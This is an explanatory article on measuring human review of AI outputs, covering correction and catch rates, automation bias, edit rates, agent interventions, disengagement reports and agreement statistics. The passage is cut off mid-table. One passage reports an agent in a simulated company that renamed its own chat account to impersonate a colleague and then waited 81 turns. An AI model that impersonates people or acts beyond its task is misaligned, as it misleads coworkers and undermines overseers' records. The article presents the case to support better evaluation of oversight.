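# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI systems: measuring corrections, disagreements and the reviewer's power to intervene

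## What human review of AI output is and what can be measured

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system produces and can accept, change or reject it. Engineers and regulators often call this having a "human in the loop". For example, a doctor reads a report that a program has drafted from a scan, or a caseworker checks a recommended decision on a benefit claim. Organisations use human review when a model is useful but still makes mistakes that matter. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight for high-risk uses.

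Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something has to change. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer's signature does not show that the review works. They also warn that reviewers can add errors, and that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

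An evaluation should therefore determine how often the model's output needs correction, where the reviewers and the model disagree, and who is right when they do. It should also determine whether the reviewers can understand what they approve, and stop or change it in time.

### Before, after or during

The common arrangements differ in when the person looks.

Under approval before effect, an AI system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, an email program drafts a reply, and its user reads the draft before pressing "send". Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can work the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default setting in which the agent asks its user before it runs a command or modifies a file. The great advantage of this arrangement is that a wrong output can do little damage while it waits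 for approval. However, a person must decide on every output, and Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

Other organisations check a sample of outputs afterwards. For example, the manager of an online shop reads fifty of last week's conversations between customers and the shop's chatbot. Those customers already have their answers, so the check mostly protects later customers, although the manager may still be able to put an individual case right. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where a senior radiologist might audit diagnoses that colleagues reached with an AI tool. They call this oversight "systemic", as opposed to "real-time" oversight of single outputs, and it often draws on data from days or weeks of use. Some faults show up only across many cases. A reviewer who sees one decision at a time may never notice that a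 system treats one group of people worse than another.

In the remaining arrangement, a person supervises the system while it acts. On a motorway, a car with lane-keeping assistance steers itself, and the driver watches and takes the wheel if it drifts, but doesn't approve its steering in advance. Writers on autonomous weapons describe a person who can only abort an action as "on the loop", and a person who must start it as "in the loop".

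Users of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps on their own, move between these arrangements as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, experienced users let the agent run without approving each action more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. According to a summary reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff, new users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% with experience. Counting only approvals would miss the increase in interruptions and make oversight appear to have declined. However, more interruptions do not prove that users stepped in at the right moments.

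How review is arranged also determines what an evaluator can count. With approval, the unit is one output and the reviewer's decision about it. With sampling, every rate describes the sample and applies to the other outputs only if the sample resembles them. With supervision, the unit is an action or a stretch of actions, and an intervention counts as a correction only if it comes in time, as when a driver takes the wheel early enough to avoid a collision.

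### Four outcomes and five rates

Each reviewed output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either lets it stand or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The table gives invented numbers for each outcome at a shop where a model recommends paying or refusing 1,000 refund claims and a member of staff reviews each recommendation.

| | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer changes or rejects it |
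|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong (100) | Wrong output accepted: 40 | Wrong output corrected: 60 |
| The output is right (900) | Right output accepted: 855 | Right output changed: 45 |

The basic measures all come from these four cells.

- Error prevalence is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong and so needed correction, whether or not anyone corrected them. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.
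- The correction rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers changed or rejected, rightly or wrongly. Staff changed 60 wrong and 45 right recommendations, which makes 10.5%.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false-correction rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers change or reject: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Residual error is the share of outputs still wrong after review, including errors that the reviewer introduced. The 40 that slipped through and the 45 that staff spoiled add up to 8.5%.

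A refund claim has only two possible answers, so any change to a recommendation either corrects an error or introduces one. With written text, a reviewer may also replace one mistake with another or reword a correct sentence without harming it, so evaluators need to check the final version as well as whether the reviewer changed the text.

In the example, the correction rate (10.5%) is close to the error prevalence (10%). But staff missed 40 of the 100 errors, and nearly half of their corrections made things worse, so review reduced the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 85. A manager who saw only the two rates might well believe that staff were catching about as many errors as there were.

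How often people correct outputs is a different measure from how often outputs need correcting, and even when the two rates match, people may be correcting the wrong outputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a model that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. In 300 yes-or-no decisions, for example, the model would get 200 right and people would override it 100 times. If all 100 overrides fall on the model's mistakes, every final decision is right. If they all fall on correct recommendations, the model's 100 mistakes stand, people add another 100, and only 33.3% of the final decisions are right.

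Real figures have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and also takes the figure as a sign that manual review can become habitual. Both may be true, and the figure doesn't show whether the 3% that users rejected were nearly all the prompts that deserved refusal, a small part of them, or largely the wrong ones. Anthropic uses the number to support a setting that asks users for approval less often, so it has a stake in one of the readings.

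A log of accepted and changed outputs is enough to calculate the correction rate, but the other measures in the list require knowing which outputs were wrong. To determine that, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of what the right output was, made independently of both the model and the reviewer. Much of the labour in evaluating human review goes into obtaining this standard.

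Signal detection theory, from psychology, fits a table of this shape. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to describe the reviewer's job as picking out a signal, the wrong output, from background noise. Correcting a wrong output is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and changing a right output is a false alarm. The theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their readiness to object. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will correct more wrong outputs but also change more right ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

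The four cells do not show whether the model's advice caused the reviewer's mistake. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without it. To distinguish the two situations, researchers have people decide first, then show them the model's advice and let them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the results. When the first answer was right and the advice wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the first answer is "correct self-reliance". When the first answer was wrong and the advice right, switching is "correct AI reliance" and keeping the first answer is "incorrect self-reliance". The scheme excludes the remaining cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or merely agreed with it.

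Authors define over-reliance and under-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies "over-reliance" to any acceptance of incorrect advice and "under-reliance" to the rejection of correct advice that makes the joint result worse than it could have been. In a narrower sense, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output when the reviewer would have been right alone, and under-reliance means rejecting a right output and ending with a worse answer. The narrower sense is more useful for evaluation because it separates harm caused by the model's advice from a lack of expertise, which calls for a different remedy.

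### Where the doubts about review come from

Doubts about human checking predate current AI. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) discussed control rooms in the process industries, with examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

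To take over from automation, an operator needs skills that the automation has kept them from practising. Their manual control becomes less precisely timed, they find it hard to recall knowledge they haven't used, and they lack a feel for the plant's current state because they haven't been running it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Operators don't have that time in an emergency, which is also when the plant is most likely to need unusual actions.

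Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought it unwise to raise the rate of computer failures artificially to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system. If an organisation installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, a human also has no clear basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

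Not all of this applies to someone reading a draft letter. Bainbridge's operators faced fast physical processes, and she acknowledged that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her points about lost skill and sudden takeover apply most to supervising a system while it acts. The vigilance problem plausibly affects anyone who checks a model that is nearly always right, and the logical difficulty applies to every arrangement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) restates that difficulty for modern AI, with medical diagnosis as a typical case, as one in which the system should overcome people's imperfections but the same people have to oversee it.

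Later research named two problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is insufficient checking of automation that seems reliable. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite that information.

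Skitka's first experiment measured both. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, keeping a target aligned with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and said what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught only about a third, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

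The students relied on the aid when it was wrong even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain this result. The group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit while also operating a joystick, so we can infer little from the exact rates about a radiologist or a judge. The omission errors point to a practical problem with counting corrections. When a model's mistake is to flag nothing, there may be no entry in the log for a reviewer to correct, and an evaluation that looks only at flagged cases will miss the mistake.

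There is also evidence that human review can work, including in the situation that Bainbridge thought impossible. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked legal requirements for default judgments, the rulings that courts issue when a defendant does not respond. People working alone performed worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but those working with it still caught most of its mistakes. To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted the cases in which assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. They found few such cases for any single requirement, though some across the full range, and reviewers gained more accuracy from adopting correct recommendations than they lost from adopting wrong ones. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can therefore still improve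 on its results, provided the two do not make mistakes on the same cases.

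## Counting corrections to texts, code and agents' work

Two organisations with the same model and equally careful reviewers can report very different correction rates because they count different things. Suppose that a clinic's model drafts a reply to a patient and a doctor makes these changes before sending it:

| Model's version | Final version | Reason | Severity if nobody had corrected it (0 to 5) |
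|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | "Dear Mrs Jansen" | Style | 0 |
| "Take 50 mg once a day" | "Take 5 mg once a day" | Wrong dose | 4 |
| (nothing) | "Stop taking it if you develop a rash" | Missing warning | 3 |

The clinic could record one corrected reply, three changes or twelve word edits (three in the greeting, one in the dose and eight in the warning). Each count is accurate, so the clinic has to decide which one it needs before it starts counting.

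### Setting up the log

The evaluator first chooses the unit to count. Single decisions and actions are natural units, but text can be counted by sentence or by document. Counting documents is easy but gives a coarse result. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that nurses in Taiwan revised between about 51% and 86% of AI-drafted handover documents in late 2024, depending on the hospital, shift and month. This kind of count does not distinguish fixing a comma from adding a missing allergy.

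The system must then save the model's version before anyone edits it, along with the version that takes effect. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, show how to count the corrections between two such versions. They took 200 notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations between doctors and patients at a Californian medical centre. A program compared the drafts with the final notes word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers grouped these into 713 "edit units", each the smallest run of sentences that contained a complete change, because a person can judge a unit of this size more easily than a single word. In one example, the dose of an epilepsy drug changed from "one pump" in the draft to 500 mg in the final note.

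Next, someone records the reason for each change. Guo and colleagues had eight coders sort the edit units by content, and a unit could belong to several categories. Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the units and medication in 27.3%, while changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. The coders' agreement was moderate, at 0.568 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These categories describe what changed, but it is often hard to infer the reason from that. A doctor who alters a dose may be correcting the model, or may have changed the prescription after the model wrote its draft. It therefore helps to ask reviewers to pick a reason as they make each change, from a short list such as "wrong", "missing", "my preference" and "facts have changed". A log of these reasons cannot establish whether the reviewer was right.

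The measured rate of AI draft use can depend heavily on the denominator and on what counts as use. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 919 replies at a Dutch university hospital, where clinicians could start from an AI draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 529 cases, or 58%. In 302 of those, the reply they sent had less than a 10% word match with the draft, and some of these clinicians may have opened the draft by accident. The remaining 227 replies are 43% of those that began with a draft and 25% of all replies. The hospital could accurately report its rate of draft use as 58% or 25%, depending on whether it counted replies that kept little of the draft. Even 25% may be good for the field, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world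 pilots seldom used drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending.

Finally, someone grades how severe each error would have been if nobody had corrected it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors to do this for notes that an AI system had drafted during a two-month pilot in 2024. The scale ran from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer scored 1, and a wrong dose in the treatment plan scored 4. The doctors rated 356 notes and reported 142 errors. Of those errors, 23 (16%) scored 4 or 5, and they appeared in 19 of the notes (5.3%). Each doctor rated notes from their own consultations, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were subjective. An organisation that copies the method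 could have two people grade some of the same notes to see how far they agree.

### Corrections that leave no trace

Comparing drafts with final texts misses some corrections, such as when a reviewer discards a whole draft. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker examined 1,570 drafted replies to patients. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used, 0.69 in the 1,438 they had discarded, and 0.65 overall. The checker can make mistakes, but evaluating only the used drafts would clearly have underestimated the model's error rate. Counting every unused draft as a rejection would also be wrong, because clinicians may never have opened some of them. A log should therefore distinguish "not opened" from "read and rejected".

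Repeated prompting also hides corrections. A reviewer who dislikes a draft can tell the model to try again and accept the fifth version without changing a word. If the log keeps only that version, the output will appear to have needed no correction. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing the model's draft directly or instructing the model to change it. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. The log should keep every version with the instruction that produced it, so that corrections can be counted from the first version.

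Reviewers also correct outputs outside the review itself. A caseworker may accept a recommended payment and then change the amount in the payment system, or a programmer may approve code and repair it a week later. To find these corrections, the evaluator needs an identifier that links each output to later records, and a fixed follow-up period. Without a fixed period, outputs from January will appear worse than those from June because people have had longer to find their faults.

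### Edit rate, time and effort

Machine-translation researchers have long needed to measure how much work a draft leaves for a person. In one of their standard measures, human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), an editor changes the machine's translation only as far as necessary to make it fluent and accurate. Then:

HTER = number of word edits ÷ number of words in the corrected text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words to another place. If the corrected reply to Mrs Jansen has 115 words, its twelve edits give an edit rate of 12 ÷ 115, or 10.4%. One of the twelve corrects a tenfold error in the dose. If the doctor had missed that error and made the other eleven edits, the rate would have been 9.6%, a difference nobody would notice in a monthly average. If she had corrected only the dose, the text would have had 105 words and a rate of about 1%. The edit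 rate measures only the amount of rewriting, so it has to be reported with a severity grade.

The rate divides the number of edits by the length of the corrected text, so it can exceed 100%. A reviewer who cuts a draft from 300 words to 100 makes at least 200 deletions, for a rate of at least 200%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues instead calculated "words adjusted" from the difference in word count between the draft and the reply, so a complete rewrite of the same length would score zero.

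The count also depends on which text the draft is compared with. HTER uses a corrected version of the draft because two people writing independently will word the same message differently. In the Dutch study, when clinicians declined to use a draft and wrote their own reply from scratch, the median word overlap between the two was 16%. Some of those drafts were presumably unsuitable, but different wording must account for part of the gap. The same caution applies to estimates made before a system goes into use. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), for example, predicts how much editing drafts would need by comparing them with clinicians' own responses.

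Outside translation research, few reviewers make only necessary changes. The supplier of the system that Taylor and colleagues studied calculates an edit rate, the same kind of ratio as HTER. The median note had an edit rate of 9.0%, and doctors left 14.9% of notes untouched. Both figures cover only the 960 notes, out of 7,545, for which the supplier could provide data. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists had a median edit rate of 34.4%, yet they gave a perfect quality score to all 26 notes they rated. The most likely explanation is that they rewrote drafts in which they saw no errors, but there were only three of these specialists, and the edit rate comes from 21 notes that may not be the same ones they rated.

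Editing time should be measured separately and should include reading, because timing only from the first keystroke can show a false saving. The Dutch clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds composing the reply, compared with 88 seconds for those who began with a blank page, but they took longer to start (53 seconds compared with 34). Total times were 153 and 157 seconds respectively, a difference well within chance.

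Mental effort can be high even when there is little typing, as when someone checks a fluent paragraph for one false statement. Evaluators usually ask people to rate their effort on a short scale right after the task, and some use long pauses as an indirect sign of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long, but they did not measure this.

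### Rare and severe errors

The errors that matter most are often too rare to appear in a small sample. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 outputs and finds no severe errors. If the true rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes that chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 1%. For any reasonably large sample of *n* outputs with no severe errors, this upper limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

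A severe error rate of 1% may be far too high. If a clinic sends 50,000 replies a year and finds no severe errors in a sample of 300, there could still be up to 500 among the year's replies. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, it would have to check about 3,000 replies and find no severe errors. The 26 perfect notes from the ear, nose and throat specialists are compatible with an error rate as high as about 11%.

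When a sample contains severe errors, the evaluator should give a range as well as a rate. For the 19 notes in 356, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 8.2%. The real uncertainty is larger, because notes by the same doctor resemble one another and the pilot's doctors had volunteered to use the system. The rule of three also assumes that checkers recognise every severe error they see. If they overlook half of them, the limit for 300 clean outputs doubles to about 2%.

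### Merged and reverted code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a "pull request", which colleagues can review before someone merges it. A later change that undoes a merged one is called a revert. Software companies record merges and reverts automatically, so it is tempting to use their rates in place of a correction rate.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rates may reveal little. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Meanwhile, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated AI review rose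 from about 19% to about 84%.

People also commented less often on the pull requests they still reviewed. Across all pull requests, the share reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The stable 50% is misleading because the total includes requests that no person reviewed. Among the requests people reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from a little over half to roughly 70%.

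A merged pull request may still have been corrected, since its author may have rewritten the AI's code before submitting it and reviewers may have asked for changes before approving it. He and colleagues add that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automatic. They consider reverts more informative, because careless approval should increase the share of pull requests that are reverted. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose faster, so the share fell. Developers also did not open bug fixes more often than new features in the week or two after merging AI-authored work. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but people revert only the faults they notice, and most faults call for a repair rather than a revert.

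Results from this one company may not carry over to others, and it placed no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that AI-generated pull requests are merged less often than human ones. In its analysis of 40,214 requests, the submitter's attributes had the strongest influence on whether a request was merged. He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found no difference in merge rate between AI-authored requests and others. Differences in raw merge rates may therefore be due more to who uses AI than to what the AI produces.

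Weighting matters for the same reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a minority of very prolific contributors caused it.

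### Interventions in agents' work

An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and a person can step in at any of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months of agent use by the company's own research staff, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The figure excludes tasks that failed, whether despite help or because nobody helped. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. OpenAI does not define an intervention, which could be anything from rescuing a failing experiment to answering a question or changing one's mind about the goal.

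The share of tasks with at least one intervention rises with task length even if the agent is equally reliable throughout. If an agent needs help in 10% of one-hour stretches, independently of one another, it will need help in 10% of one-hour tasks and 47% of six-hour tasks (1 − 0.9⁶). Interventions per hour or per hundred actions allow a fairer comparison between short and long tasks. The log should also keep the total number of interventions in each task, because a task with one intervention and a task with twenty count equally toward the share.

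Intervention can also come long after the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The visible failure typically came after a further 67% of the run. These percentages are provisional, since an AI model annotated the runs and disagreed with earlier human annotators on many of them, partly because the humans had looked for the decisive mistake rather than the first one.

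One run they describe shows why a log of an agent's work needs to record more than the final output. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. A reviewer who saw only the end would record an unfinished task. Supplying the code's location would finish the task but leave the account with the wrong name. A useful record therefore includes the step where the error occurred, the step where someone noticed it, what that person did and which effects remained.

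### The case of self-driving disengagements

California's self-driving car tests produced the best-known public count of human interventions. From 2014 the state required companies to report each year how often their test cars "disengaged". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the driver had to take over at once for safety. Journalists and campaigners ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

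For the last full year of reports, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated these averages from the state's data:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

A takeover depends on the driver as well as the car, so Zoox's apparent advantage of more than ninety times over Nuro may not come only from better cars. A company that tells its drivers to act at the first doubt will report more takeovers. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that when a car might have coped without the driver, some companies might report the takeover and others might not. In 2023 three companies reported no disengagements, including Cruise, which lost its permits that year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Location also matters, since drivers have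 less reason to intervene on an empty suburban road than in a city centre. The reports also left out cars in commercial service, which excluded many millions of Waymo's miles.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had warned against such rankings, stating in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It has since abolished the reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The DMV thus read the rule more broadly than the Assembly, whose definition covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Given this difference between two public bodies, it is unsurprising that companies also applied the rule differently.

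New California regulations on autonomous vehicles took effect on 28 April 2026. Companies that test with a driver must report each time the driver took over because a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking during tests and driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them. They must report collisions and miles travelled, including for cars in commercial service. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that monthly reporting starts on 26 August 2026 and that the first quarterly reports are due by 30 September. A car's instruments can check hard braking against a numerical threshold, but someone must still decide whether a malfunction caused a takeover.

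## Finding where reviewers and the model disagree, and who is right

An evaluator has to examine cases to find out who was right in a disagreement. That takes a lot of work, so it helps to know first how much the reviewers and the model disagree, and on what.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the model and the reviewer give the same answer. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. Suppose both check the same 1,000 payments for fraud, each flags 50, and 25 payments appear on both lists.

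| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 25 | 25 |
| Model does not flag it | 25 | 925 |

They agree on 950 payments, or 95%. But both leave most payments alone, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

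If each flagged 5% of payments at random, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them and neither would flag 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. With observed agreement of 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose that each flags 500 payments and 475 appear on both lists. They still disagree on 50 payments, so raw agreement stays at 95%, but chance agreement falls to 50%, so kappa rises to 0.90. Kappa depends on how common each answer is as well as on how often the raters differ, which is known as the prevalence problem. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) but had a kappa of only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 shared answers were "yes". Changing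 the shared answers to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can be negative when agreement is high. If the model and the reviewer each flagged 25 payments and had none in common, they would agree on 95% of payments with a kappa just below zero.

The low kappa is informative, although statisticians call this result a paradox. In the fraud example, when one of the two flags a payment, the other flags it only half the time, which the 95% agreement doesn't show. A common alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is 0.90 in both versions of the example because, for two possible answers, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. It removes the prevalence problem by ignoring the difference between the two versions. It is safer to publish all four counts and avoid comparing kappas between places with very different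 rates of errors or flags.

When the possible answers have an order, such as four grades of urgency, weighted kappa treats a disagreement of three grades as worse than a disagreement of one. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, ordered or unordered answers, and missing ratings, so it suits a team of ten reviewers who each see only some of the cases.

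Reviewers should ideally give their own answer before they see the model's, because agreement measured afterwards partly reflects the model's influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail and saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had.

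### Agreement between people as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.47 might be poor for reading a printed date but excellent for judging whether a joke is offensive. The natural comparison is how much competent people agree with one another on the same cases. If two experienced doctors agree with a kappa of 0.5, nobody should expect a model to reach 0.8 with either of them.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal test of whether a language model can stand in for a human rater. It works as follows:

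1. At least three people and the model judge the same cases, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and compares that person's answers, and the model's, with those of the remaining people. For each case, the evaluator records whether the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and vice versa.
3. A statistical test checks whether the model does better than the person, after an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The allowance is 10 percentage points when the people are casual online workers and 20 when they are experts.
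4. The evaluator repeats this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can pass while matching the group slightly less well than a person would. The test result can also differ from what accuracy alone would suggest. In one task, people chose which of 16 relationships linked two words, and any two people agreed only 33% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority answer in 39% of cases and passed. In another task, experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and agreed 66% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority in 68% of cases and failed. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

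Those models date from 2024, but the test is still needed for newer ones. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) devised a version that does not require the same people to judge every case. It replaces one of three human answers on each case with the model's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the dataset where people agreed most closely, with an alpha of 0.90.

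Passing does not prove that a model is accurate, since the test compares it only with people. The test did well on one dataset, a collection of small photographs with known answers, where it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But a model that makes the same mistakes as people will agree with them, which Omar and colleagues recognise as a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings. They also found in simulations that a model answering at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

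In an evaluation of human review, the test is most useful for deciding whether a model can take over some of the rating work, such as a first pass over thousands of old cases. It doesn't show whether the organisation can stop reviewing the original model's output, because a rating model that is as good as one more rater may not be good enough for the decision at stake.

### Locating the disagreements

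An overall agreement rate can hide a serious problem with one type of case. Suppose a reviewer and a model agree on 97% of 900 claims written in the country's main language and 77% of 100 claims written in other languages. Overall agreement is 95%. An evaluator should therefore break disagreements down by type of case, group of people affected, model confidence and individual reviewer.

Sorting a model's errors by type of case can reveal a problem with the categories. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a trial in British hospitals in which the AI system missed 11 positive cases in one phase and six in the next. Nine of the 11 and all six were ASAP, a suspicious finding that falls short of a cancer diagnosis. ASAP lacks clear criteria, and pathologists often disagree about it. More training data might not help much when the people labelling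 it cannot agree on what belongs in the category.

The direction of disagreement matters too. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a language model graded explanations written for patients and agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of 1,200 grades. In 102 cases, the model called an explanation ambiguous that the panel accepted. It gave the top grade to an explanation that the panel considered inaccurate in only two cases. A grader that agreed with the panel as often but was usually too lenient would be far more dangerous.

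The model's confidence scores can help the evaluator choose which disagreements to examine first. When a reviewer disagrees with an output that the model gave 99% confidence, either the model is badly wrong or the reviewer has probably made a mistake, and both are worth knowing. If reviewers disagree with high-confidence outputs as often as with low-confidence ones, the scores are a poor guide to which outputs need review. The evaluator should decide in advance how to break the results into groups, because among twenty small groups one will often look unusual by chance.

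Once the disagreements are found, someone has to read a sample of them and record why each occurred. The reasons below cover most cases, with examples from the shop that uses a model to recommend refunds.

| Reason | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model reads "arrived broken" as a change of mind | Correct the model or its instructions |
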